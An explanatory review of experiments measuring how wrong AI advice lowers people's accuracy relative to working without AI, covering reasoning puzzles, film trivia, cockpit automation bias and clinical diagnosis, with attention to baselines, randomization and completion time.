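# Wrong AI Advice Compared with No AI: Effects on Accuracy and Time, and the Cost of Correcting Errors

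## The comparison and how it is measured

People consult AI systems for answers, diagnoses, translations and computer code, and some of the output is wrong. Researchers who study AI advice want to know how much worse people do on a task when they receive a wrong output than when they have no AI. Their work may be less accurate if the wrong output replaces a correct answer they would have reached alone. It may also take longer, because somebody has to notice, check and fix the error. Psychologists were studying this problem in the 1990s, with students and pilots in simulated cockpits.

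Two people are given a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? The answer is five cents. Ten cents, the answer that first comes to mind, would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. One person has a pencil. The other has a chatbot, which answers ten cents and adds a short, confident explanation. The comparison is which of them is more often right and which finishes sooner.

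Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested accuracy by giving 359 people seven puzzles of this type. They randomly assigned 121 people to work alone and 238 to work with a chatbot they could open or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot return the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random for each puzzle. The people working alone answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those with the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave attribute the pattern to "cognitive surrender", their name for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny.

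The unaided baseline of 45.8% is the accuracy of comparable people who do the same task without AI. The wrong-advice loss, here 14.3 percentage points, is this baseline minus the accuracy of people offered wrong advice on the same items.

### Three comparisons

The difference between results with wrong AI advice and results with no advice shows whether people would have done better without the AI.

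Many experiments have no unaided group and compare wrong advice with right advice instead. In Shaw and Nave's data, that gap is 39.5 points, which combines a gain of 25.2 points from right advice and a loss of 14.3 from wrong advice. Without the unaided group, nobody could separate these effects. If that group had scored 31.5%, the same gap would have meant that wrong advice did no harm. The gap does measure influence well, meaning how closely people's answers follow the AI's advice.

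A researcher can also ask people for an answer, show them the advice, and let them answer again. The researcher can then see when a particular person abandons a correct answer, which isn't possible when comparing separate groups. But everyone in this design has already worked on the problem before seeing the advice. A person who has just calculated five cents can compare that answer with the chatbot's ten, whereas a person who opens the chatbot first may never calculate anything. Wrong advice may well reduce accuracy less in this design than when people see the advice first. Some people also change their answers on a second look without any advice, so the design still needs a group that simply answers twice. It is nearly useless for measuring time saved, because every participant has to complete the task unaided before the advice appears.

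Reviewers in medicine now insist on a comparison group that works without AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) argues that researchers should directly measure clinicians with and without AI instead of inferring a benefit from the model's accuracy. When a trial lacks the comparison its conclusion needs, Sánchez rates the conclusion as only a signal for generating hypotheses.

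### Why the wrong advice has to be random

People who accepted a wrong answer have an accuracy of zero by definition. If a researcher compares only these people with the baseline of 45.8%, the chatbot seems to have lowered their accuracy by nearly 46 points.

That figure is much too high. Some of these people would have written "ten cents" anyway. They also chose to accept the answer, and people who do that differ from those who don't even before they see any advice. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, participants who trusted AI more opened the chatbot and followed its errors more often, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer of its errors.

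The published percentages give a rough estimate of the exaggeration. Participants opened the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles where it would give a wrong answer, and they adopted that answer 79.8% of the times they opened it, so they adopted the wrong answer on about 42% of these puzzles. If the chatbot changed nothing on the other 58%, the whole 14.3-point fall in accuracy comes from that 42%. Dividing 14.3 by 42 gives about 0.34, so roughly one in three adopted errors replaced an answer that would have been right, and the rest replaced answers that would have been wrong anyway.

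By the same arithmetic, the people who did not adopt the error were right about 54% of the time, more often than the group working alone. This is probably because many of the people likely to get these puzzles wrong had followed the chatbot and so were excluded from the figure, rather than because wrong advice improved anyone's reasoning.

A similar problem arises when researchers sort participants by how much they use the AI. In a second experiment, Shaw and Nave looked separately at participants who had opened the chatbot at least twice. Without time pressure, this group solved 20.4% of the wrong-advice puzzles, against a baseline of 46.9%. This 26.5-point difference is nearly double the loss in the first experiment, but it combines the effect of the advice with the effect of whatever led these people to keep opening the chatbot.

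A fair test therefore assigns the wrong advice at random and counts everyone to whom it was available, including those who ignored it. Medical statisticians call this intention-to-treat analysis. The result depends on how often people look at the advice. The 14.3 points come from participants who left the chatbot closed almost half the time, and a tool that shows its suggestion unasked might do more damage with the same errors. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) proposes estimating both the effect of having the algorithm available and a separate effect for the decisions in which people comply with it.

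The puzzles that get wrong AI answers also need to be chosen at random. An AI system may well make most of its mistakes on hard questions, which people without AI also tend to get wrong. Comparing people's accuracy after those mistakes with the average accuracy of people working alone would then attribute the effect of hard questions to the AI's advice. Random selection removes this problem but makes the experiment less realistic. Few people would keep using a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and real mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than the intuitive wrong answers used in the experiment.

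A study can randomize people or single decisions. Randomizing decisions, so that each participant works with the AI on some items and without it on others, is cheaper, but habits carry over. Someone who has relied on an algorithm for twenty cases may approach the twenty-first differently even when the algorithm is off. Wang and Baiocchi show that randomizing by decision gives biased estimates if people grow more deferential with exposure, tire of alerts, or gradually learn when to trust the tool. Of the 274 randomized trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour.

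Shaw and Nave's first experiment avoids the difficulty, since its unaided group never had the chatbot. In their later experiments, everyone had the chatbot for all but one randomly placed puzzle, which served as the baseline. The baseline in the second experiment was 46.9%, close to the 45.8% for people who never had a chatbot. Using these puzzles as the baseline therefore probably did little harm over a session of seven puzzles, but one could not assume the same over months of daily use.

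### Why time means little without accuracy

Completion time runs from receiving a task to handing in the answer, and it includes prompting, waiting, checking and repair. On its own it can be badly misleading. Suppose the person with the chatbot copies the wrong answer, "ten cents", in fifteen seconds, while the person with the pencil takes a minute to reach the correct answer, five. The chatbot user is faster but has handed in an escaped error, which takes no time to deal with until somebody notices it. That time may then be spent by a colleague or a customer, and the experiment does not measure it.

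A more careful user reads the chatbot's explanation, doubts it, works out the problem and gives the right answer after ninety seconds, which is a worse result on time. Wrong advice can therefore shorten the measured time of the people it harms most and lengthen that of people who still answer correctly.

People also trade accuracy for speed without AI. When Shaw and Nave limited people to thirty seconds per puzzle, accuracy without a chatbot was 32.6%, compared with 46.9% with no time limit. A difference in completion time between two groups is hard to interpret unless their work was equally good or the researcher adds the time later spent dealing with errors to each group's total. Shaw and Nave's main results concern accuracy and confidence, so they don't show who finishes sooner.

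Counting escaped errors can take years of follow-up. MASAI, a Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to mammography with AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support cut the reading workload by 44%. To check whether this saving came from overlooking tumours, the researchers also counted interval cancers, which surface between two screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, so there was no sign that radiologists had saved time by missing cancers. MASAI tested the AI's right and wrong outputs together, so it does not provide a separate measure of wrong-advice loss.

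### The question in automation research

The problem arose in aviation long before it did with chatbots. To reduce human error, engineers had installed cockpit computers that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions, but psychologists began to suspect that the computers were also causing a new kind of error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by comparing error rates in a simulated flight task with and without such a computer. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), this was the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's aid.

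Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges, responding when one entered its red zone. Half of the students had only these instruments. The other half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail and told them the instruments were always right.

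Each student faced 100 events, and the aid handled 88 of them correctly. On six others, it failed to give a prompt when it should have, and a student who missed the problem as a result made an *omission error*. On the remaining six, its recommendation conflicted with the instrument readings, and a student who followed it made a *commission error*.

The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while the students without it missed 0.18 of the same events (3%). That is a loss of about 38 percentage points in accuracy relative to a proper control group. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations (65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Skitka points out that this rate has no control group comparison, because the students without the aid had no recommendations to follow. Excessive trust in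 the aid does not easily explain the errors, because the students guessed that it was right a little over 81% of the time, and it was actually 94% reliable both in announcing events and in recommending the right response.

In the study by Skitka and colleagues, students gave more correct responses over all 100 events with the automated aid (88.67) than without it (83.68), according to the figures in the NASA report. The abstract says that participants without automation outperformed those with a very but not perfectly reliable aid, which is true of the events on which the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid gained about 11.2 correct responses on the 88 events it handled correctly. They lost 2.3 on the events without a prompt and, by subtraction, about 3.9 on the wrong recommendations, for a net gain of 5. A loss from wrong advice, however large, therefore does not show whether people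 are better off with the tool overall.

Researchers describe both kinds of error as *automation bias*, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it more loosely as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and Wang and Baiocchi note that some researchers use it as another name for overreliance. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats it as overlapping with complacency and gives attention a central role in both. Overreliance is better kept separate, as the behaviour of following AI advice when it is wrong. Researchers can count it without knowing why it happened, whereas automation bias is a claim about the reason. Neither is the same as a loss, since a person who would have answered ten cents anyway, and gives that answer after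 consulting the chatbot, has over-relied but done no worse than without it.

In a simulation reported by Aviation Today, professional pilots saw a false warning of an engine fire on a display. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, even though the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of fire and they later said in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose one. Their overreliance was close to total, but no pilots flew the same scenario without the false message, so it is unknown how much worse the message made their decisions. In a separate study that compared crews with different equipment, 75% of those with automatic sensing shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those using traditional paper checklists.

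## Wrong answers to reasoning and factual questions

The students and pilots in the cockpit experiments could check the computer's messages against their instruments. People who ask a chatbot a question can often check its reply only against their own reasoning or memory. Two research teams have measured how a wrong reply affects accuracy in this situation, and both included an unaided group. Shaw and Nave used puzzles that people can check with some arithmetic. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used film trivia, which people can check only if they remember the film.

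### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, effortful thinking (System 2). Shaw and Nave add System 3, the reasoning that an AI system does outside a person's head. They call it cognitive offloading when someone hands part of a problem to a tool, such as a calculator, and keeps thinking about the rest, and cognitive surrender when that thinking stops. They think surrender can be rational, because deferring to a system that is usually right can be a good policy. They predict that the accuracy of people who surrender will rise and fall with the accuracy of the AI.

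Shaw and Nave tested this in three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 answers, and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. They posted the paper as a preprint on SSRN in January 2026. They built a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, into the survey. It responded normally on any topic except the puzzle on the screen.

In Study 1, which produced the 14.3-point loss, participants opened the chatbot about as often when it was going to be right (54.4% of puzzles) as when it was going to be wrong, since they couldn't tell in advance. Once they had opened it, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. They caught some errors, but not many given how easy the puzzles' answers are to check.

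Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence, which averaged 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for those working alone. Confidence was not reliably lower among people who happened to get more wrong advice. Some of the extra confidence was justified. If right and wrong advice were equally common, people with the chatbot would have solved about 51% of the puzzles, 5 or 6 points more than the unaided group, but their confidence was nearly 12 points higher. Study 3 is more informative because participants rated their confidence in each answer separately. They were more confident on puzzles with the chatbot (82.2%) than on the one without it (77.5%), and about equally confident whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong.

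Across all three experiments, people who opened the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time. Shaw and Nave count all these cases as cognitive surrender, but they infer this from the answer alone. A participant would count as having surrendered even if they worked on the bat-and-ball puzzle, arrived at the wrong answer of ten cents themselves and then found that the chatbot agreed. The 73.2% is therefore better read as a rate of overreliance. Shaw and Nave also count people who rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle as "offloading", although these people seem to have done the work themselves.

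**Time pressure.** Study 2 had 485 participants, about half of whom had a thirty-second limit per puzzle. Those with the limit opened the chatbot slightly less often than those without it (on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9%). When they opened it and it was wrong, they followed it about as often (72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6%).

Relative to working alone, wrong advice did not hurt hurried people more than unhurried people. In the pooled analysis of the three experiments, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points without the chatbot, 13.5 with right advice and 11.3 with wrong advice. Shaw and Nave write that an accurate AI "buffered" the effect of time pressure. The pooled figures don't support this if it means that the time limit lowered accuracy less. But hurried people who opened the chatbot at least twice, a self-selected group, solved 71.3% of the puzzles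 when its answer was right, well above what people without a time limit managed alone, and 12.1% when it was wrong.

**Pay and feedback.** Study 3 had 450 online participants. About half of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. When these participants opened the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also accepted right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

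Incentives and feedback did not shrink the measured loss from wrong advice, although Shaw and Nave conclude that they reduce cognitive surrender. Without incentives or feedback, accuracy was 42.4% unaided and 30.7% with wrong advice, a loss of 11.7 points. With them, it was 64.2% unaided and 45.5% with wrong advice, a loss of 18.7 points. People given incentives and feedback did better in every condition, and they improved most when they had no chatbot. The unaided baseline rests on a single puzzle per person, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors gives the 7-point difference between the two losses a margin of error of about ten points either way. The loss may therefore not have grown, but nothing suggests that it fell.

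The paper's methods section mentions response times as an outcome for analysis, but the main text reports no results for them. Nave said in an interview with The Capitol Forum, a news organisation, that people who surrender to an AI that is right will be quicker (*Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”*, 2026). That prediction is plausible but unconfirmed.

### Film questions and the option to decline

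Marcoccia and colleagues' main outcome was whether people said "I don't know", which was not an outcome in Shaw and Nave's experiments. They recruited 3,132 people for five online experiments and asked everyone the same six questions, such as what colour the team's uniform is in *Bend It Like Beckham* and what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They chose minor visual details that online text rarely covers, which makes a language model likely to invent an answer. Their model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Participants could leave a question blank or write that they did not know.

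In Study 1a, people who could consult the live model declined to answer 6% of the questions, while people without AI declined 36%. The model had failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b used recorded replies from the earlier experiment instead. In Study 1b, people with AI declined 3% of the questions and people without it declined 44%.

Marcoccia and colleagues also report accuracy for the later experiments, as an exploratory analysis. In Study 3, unpaid participants without AI answered 27.8% of the questions correctly, declined 31.7% and got 40.5% wrong. Those who could ask the AI answered 10.5% correctly, declined 1.7% and got 87.8% wrong. The wrong-advice loss is 17.3 points, but the share of wrong answers rose by 47 points because people also answered questions they would otherwise have declined. This hardly matters in a quiz, but for a pharmacist or a tax adviser, a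 blank that prompts someone to look the answer up is much better than a confident mistake, and counting only right answers treats the two as equal.

Study 2 asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without AI or pay, average confidence was 29.6 and accuracy was 27.6%. With AI, confidence rose to 75.9 while accuracy fell to 10.0%. People without AI declined only 17% of questions in this experiment, about half as many as in the other experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that having to rate an answer encouraged guessing.

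Search engines and writing software increasingly show AI suggestions that users didn't request. Study 4 imitated this by placing an AI reply next to every question. Unpaid participants who saw the replies declined to answer 1.2% of the questions, compared with 34.5% for those who saw none, and got 7.2% right, compared with 27.1%. This loss of 19.9 points in accuracy is slightly larger than in Study 3, but the difference could be due to chance. Unrequested advice could do little extra harm here because unpaid participants in Study 3 had already asked for advice on 88% of the questions.

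Half of the participants in Studies 2 to 4 earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. These participants asked for advice less often than those who were not paid this way (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in Study 3). In Studies 3 and 4, those with AI also declined more, though still only 7% or 8% of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI access would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but none of the three experiments supported this. Money raised the accuracy of people with AI by 5 to 7 points in all three. Marcoccia and colleagues attribute the Study 4 improvement to people without AI in one sentence, evidently by mistake, since those people's accuracy was 27.1% with and without pay.

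### The size of the loss, and what money changes

The table gives the wrong-advice loss for each experiment that reports accuracy both for everyone offered wrong advice and for an unaided comparison. Shaw and Nave's Study 2 is missing because the paper's main text gives accuracy with wrong advice only for frequent users of the chatbot. The film experiments had no right-advice condition, so their figures cover everyone with AI access, even in the few cases where a reply was acceptable.

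| Experiment | Unaided accuracy | Accuracy with wrong advice | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | 45.8% | 31.5% | 14.3 |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | 11.7 |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 18.7 |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 2, no pay | 27.6% | 10.0% | 17.6 |
| Study 2, pay | 33.4% | 17.3% | 16.1 |
| Study 3, no pay | 27.8% | 10.5% | 17.3 |
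| Study 3, pay | 26.9% | 16.0% | 10.9 |
| Study 4 (advice shown unasked), no pay | 27.1% | 7.2% | 19.9 |
| Study 4 (advice shown unasked), pay | 27.1% | 14.3% | 12.8 |

The losses all lie between about 11 and 20 points, but they differ greatly as a share of what people could do alone. Wrong advice removed a little under a third of the correct answers on the puzzles, and between 62% and 73% on the film questions when nobody was paid. This is partly because people asked the chatbot about nearly every film question but opened it for only about half of the puzzles. The film answers may also have been harder for participants to check themselves, because a doubtful participant can work through a puzzle again, but thinking harder doesn't help much with remembering a detail such as the colour of a cartoon turtle.

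That may also explain why money had different effects. Effort improves unaided work on a puzzle, so pay and feedback raised unaided accuracy by more than 20 points and the loss from wrong advice did not shrink. In two of the three film experiments, pay did not change unaided accuracy. Almost the only way to earn more was to distrust the AI, and the loss fell by 6 or 7 points.

Shaw and Nave combined pay with feedback, so their experiment can't show which of the two helped people reject wrong answers. The film experiments offered pay without feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied the feedback instead. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. An assistant that was always wrong persuaded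 people 21% of the time when they learned the correct answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time when they didn't. Pay and feedback each seem to help, but most people who use a chatbot at home or at work aren't promptly told whether its answers are right.

### How the choice of questions affects the results

Many people give these wrong answers to the puzzles without any help. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Hagendorff and colleagues that used 150 new questions of this kind. Of the answers from 455 people, 38% were correct and 55% were the tempting wrong one. ChatGPT-4 got 96% right and never gave the tempting wrong answer.

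A capable chatbot would therefore rarely make the mistake that Shaw and Nave planted, and their choice of mistake could have made the measured loss in accuracy too small or too large. Someone who would have written "ten cents" anyway had no correct answer to lose, which lowers the measured loss. But the choice could also have raised it, because a chatbot that repeats a person's first thought is probably more convincing than one that gives an odd answer, and the same people might have rejected a different error.

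Another problem is that participants may already know the puzzles, which come from the Cognitive Reflection Test, used by researchers for two decades. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) describes sustained criticism of the test as a measure and calls for new questions to replace classic ones that too many people have already seen. A participant who remembers that the ball costs five cents is hard to mislead, so familiarity would tend to make the measured loss too small.

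The film questions avoid the problem of the tempting answer, but their scoring creates another. Marcoccia and colleagues accepted "a car" for Monica's vehicle and green, brown or blue for the turtle, so a participant who knew nothing about the film could write "a car" and score a point. With the AI, the same participant might copy "a Fiat 500", which is not on the list of acceptable answers, and presumably lose the point despite knowing no less about the film. Some of the fall in accuracy may therefore come from people replacing vague guesses with specific wrong answers. The researchers could test this by rescoring the answers and counting only the exact ones as correct.

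The recorded AI replies also show how little unpaid participants resisted wrong answers. There were 18 replies, three for each question. One described the turtle as green, which the scoring accepts, and another gave the football team white shirts with blue trim, which is partly right. A person who copied every reply would have scored between 6% and 11%. Unpaid participants with AI access scored between 7.2% and 10.5%, so on average they did hardly better than they would have by copying.

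The experiments show that people with AI access answered more questions and knew less than they thought, but not that trusting the AI was unreasonable given what they knew. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong. The participants didn't know this, because the survey never named the model or told them whether its answers were correct. The researchers also put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026. All three failed on the question about Monica's vehicle but were frequently right on the others, so a participant used to such systems had some reason to expect a good answer. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that it is untested whether people stop declining to answer to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

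The stakes were low in both projects. Based on the published rates for Study 4, a paid participant would have lost about 39 cents over the six questions if they saw AI advice and 4 cents if they didn't. A participant who declined every question would have lost nothing. People might check more carefully before signing a contract or taking a medicine, but we can't estimate how much more from the modest effect of these small sums.

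The two teams also used only thirteen questions in total. With thousands of participants, the averages for those questions are precise, but the results don't show how much the loss would vary on other questions. Shaw and Nave allowed for differences between puzzles in their statistical models and repeated the first experiment online with 81 people. The film experiments, run by a separate team with a different task and AI model, are a partial replication. They confirm that wrong AI advice can leave people below the unaided baseline, but not the size of the effect on puzzles.

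### Would wrong advice from a person do the same?

Neither project included human advisers. The Capitol Forum's editor asked Nave whether people surrender to other humans in the same way, which the study had not covered. Nave replied that AI is unusually easy to use, always available and never tired. This is a reason to expect people to ask an AI more often, but it doesn't show whether they would believe a wrong answer more readily from an AI than from a colleague.

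Marcoccia and colleagues cite older research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion. Their own participants deferred far more, but most had little opinion of their own on the questions, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Jones and colleagues compared AI and human advisers directly in their fourth experiment, and people relied on the AI 83% of the time and on the humans 65%. The advisers in that experiment argued in their own words, and some of the advice was right. People may have relied on the AI more because they trust machines, or because its arguments were better. A researcher could separate these explanations by showing everyone the same wrong text and varying only whether it appears to come from a person or an AI.

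Jones and colleagues had no unaided group, but their first experiment tests whether forming an answer beforehand protects people, because everyone had first answered the questions alone. On the last question, which the researchers chose because the participant was unsure of it, the assistant always argued against the participant's answer. It persuaded 82% of those whose original answer was correct and 76% of those whose answer was wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. Having already formed an answer evidently gives people little protection when they are not confident in it.

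## Wrong advice in medical diagnosis and in checking AI output

The people in the puzzle and film experiments risked at most a few cents and had no special training in the questions. Doctors train for years to judge the problems they might put to an AI, and they are responsible for the outcome, so one would expect them to catch more of its mistakes. Organisations have a similar expectation when they ask a person to review an AI's output before anyone acts on it. Several research teams have tested how clinicians respond to wrong advice, and one has studied people paid to judge AI output for safety.

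### Clinicians with and without wrong advice

In the largest experiment with clinicians, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed predictions from AI models to 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants working in hospitals across 13 US states. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 participants to see each prediction with an explanation and 231 to see the prediction alone.

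Each clinician read nine vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two of the vignettes had no AI prediction (HealthDay, 2023) and served as the unaided baseline.

Jabbour and colleagues found that the clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above this baseline with a standard model's predictions and explanations, and 11.3 points below it with a biased model's predictions. That loss is near the bottom of the range for the puzzles and film questions (10.9 to 19.9 points), but it is more than twice the gain from the standard model. Each clinician saw different patients at baseline and with the biased predictions, so the 11.3-point figure depends on the two sets of cases being about equally hard.

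The explanations did not help clinicians recover the accuracy they lost to biased predictions. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the explanations highlighted irrelevant information that a model was using, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this had a good reason to disregard the prediction.

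A smaller experiment shows how often doctors make the same mistake as an AI without having seen its suggestion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with a language model that played the patient, using one of 40 difficult cases each time. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses. The researchers randomly decided, case by case, whether the physician could see these suggestions, so they knew which wrong suggestion an unassisted physician would have received.

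In consultations where the assistant's suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched the error 55.8% of the time when the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time when it was hidden. More than two-thirds of the 55.8% therefore corresponds to mistakes that physicians also made when they couldn't see the suggestion. Without that comparison, the whole 55.8% would have looked like overreliance. Seeing the suggestion may explain the remaining 17 points, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). The data are compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of matching the error when the suggestion was visible to odds five times as high.

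These percentages measure how often physicians agreed with the AI's wrong diagnosis. A physician who avoided that diagnosis could still give a different wrong one, so accuracy may have fallen by less than 17 points. The assistant may also have been wrong on different cases in the two sets of consultations. It based its suggestions on the conversation, and when it was visible, it also suggested questions for the physician to ask, which could have changed the conversation.

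Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. Across all 260 consultations, the correct one was among them 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is among the authors' affiliations, though the three doctors who marked the diagnoses did not know which physicians had seen its suggestions.

Training doctors to use AI is another possible safeguard. Sánchez reviews a trial, apparently the one Qazi and colleagues conducted in 2025, in which wrong advice from a model still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. To find out whether such training reduces the loss of accuracy, researchers would have to give the same wrong advice to physicians without this training and compare both groups with physicians who had no AI.

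None of these experiments put a patient at risk, and a physician responsible for a real patient might check more carefully. Cusacovich and colleagues also told participants not to use other diagnostic aids, and the simulated patient refused requests for scans and laboratory tests. In a clinic, a test result could show that a suggestion was wrong before it did any harm. But a clinic is also busier than a quiet room at home where a doctor completes an online simulation, so the loss from wrong advice could be larger or smaller there.

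### Does experience reduce the loss?

A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues seems to show that experience protects radiologists from wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Sánchez reports that the least experienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The very experienced were right 82.3% of the time when it was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong.

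All 50 mammograms came with a suggestion, so the experiment did not measure radiologists' accuracy without one. The gap of about 60 points for inexperienced radiologists therefore combines gains from correct suggestions with losses from wrong ones, and the two can't be separated.

The comparison between the groups has the same weakness, because experienced radiologists presumably read mammograms better without AI too. Suppose that, working alone, the inexperienced would have been right on 40% of the mammograms the AI labelled wrongly, and the very experienced on 66%. Wrong suggestions would then have lowered each group's accuracy by about 20 points, and experience would not have reduced the loss. The experiment does show that the suggestions influenced the very experienced less. Their accuracy was 37 points higher with right suggestions than with wrong ones, compared with 60 points for the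 inexperienced.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) surveyed 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones online. Each participant looked for signs of injury or disease in three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, drawn at random from a set of 21. They first recorded a judgement from the images alone, then judged them again with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its stated confidence. The AI had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

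On the nine examinations that the AI got wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4% and the qualified radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%. On the twelve it got right, accuracy rose by 13.0 points among students and 14.7 points among qualified radiographers. The qualified radiographers thus appear to have lost less from bad advice while still benefiting from good advice.

That result would be encouraging if it rested on more decisions, but the final figures for wrong advice come from only 53 by students and 39 by qualified radiographers. Rainey and colleagues report statistically significant changes in accuracy only for the examinations the AI got right and for those that showed an abnormality. The published percentages also appear to be averages of the accuracy on each examination. If the correct decisions are added up instead, accuracy falls by 6.4 percentage points for students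 and 4.1 for qualified radiographers, and most of the difference between the groups disappears.

The baseline is also flawed, because participants gave their first answers on single images and their last answers on whole examinations, which contained two or more images. A fracture may be visible from one angle but not another, so people might have done better on the whole examination even without AI. In that case, the wrong diagnoses lowered accuracy more than the before-and-after figures suggest. Participants also worked on their own devices, 43% of them on a phone, which may be one reason accuracy was low throughout.

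The same data show how comparing accuracy under wrong and right advice can hide the advice's effect. Contrary to what might be expected, participants found the examinations the AI got wrong easier than those it got right, scoring 62.3% and 49.2% respectively before any AI feedback. After the feedback, the qualified radiographers scored almost the same with wrong advice (64.3%) as with right advice (65.2%). Compared with their own accuracy before the feedback, however, the advice had apparently lowered their score by about 4 points when it was wrong and raised it by nearly 15 when it was right.

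**Trainees and trained clinicians.** Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested a tool that underlines behaviours matching the criteria for autism in a child's medical notes and then suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians, about half of them still in training, each read four real cases, two with the tool and two without, and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation.

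Unaided, the participants made the right decision 66.7% of the time. When the tool was wrong, they were right in 4 of 10 decisions, with trainees right in none of their four and trained clinicians right in four of their six. Leroy and colleagues conclude that trainees are especially prone to accept the tool's errors. The difference was statistically significant, but it is based on just those ten decisions.

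Clinicians were right 66.7% of the time unaided and 40% of the time when the tool was wrong, but the gap of nearly 27 points is not a fair estimate of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. The unaided figure covers all the cases in the study, and the tool was wrong on only two of them, which may have been harder. Even with a correct suggestion, clinicians were right only 62.5% of the time, which is also below the unaided figure.

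Leroy and colleagues report results with and without the tool for one of the two cases, a child called River. Three of six clinicians decided correctly on their own, and two of six did so with the wrong suggestion, a difference of one decision. Four of the six clinicians who had the tool gave the wrong answer even though River's notes contained a sentence, left in by mistake, stating that River had autism.

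Two much larger datasets allow a comparison between amateurs and professionals. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed public data from several earlier experiments. In one, 244 people without special expertise made 24 judgements about art. In another, 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology made 24 judgements in that field. In each experiment, the AI's advice was misleading for five of the 24 judgements.

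Liu's baseline is each person's first answer on those five trials, given before the advice appeared, rather than the answers of a separate unaided group. The answers before and after the advice concern the same cases, so the comparison accounts for how hard the cases were. Accuracy fell by 17.2 points in art and 7.1 points in dermatology. As with the X-rays, everyone had already thought about the problem before seeing the advice, which may have limited the loss of accuracy.

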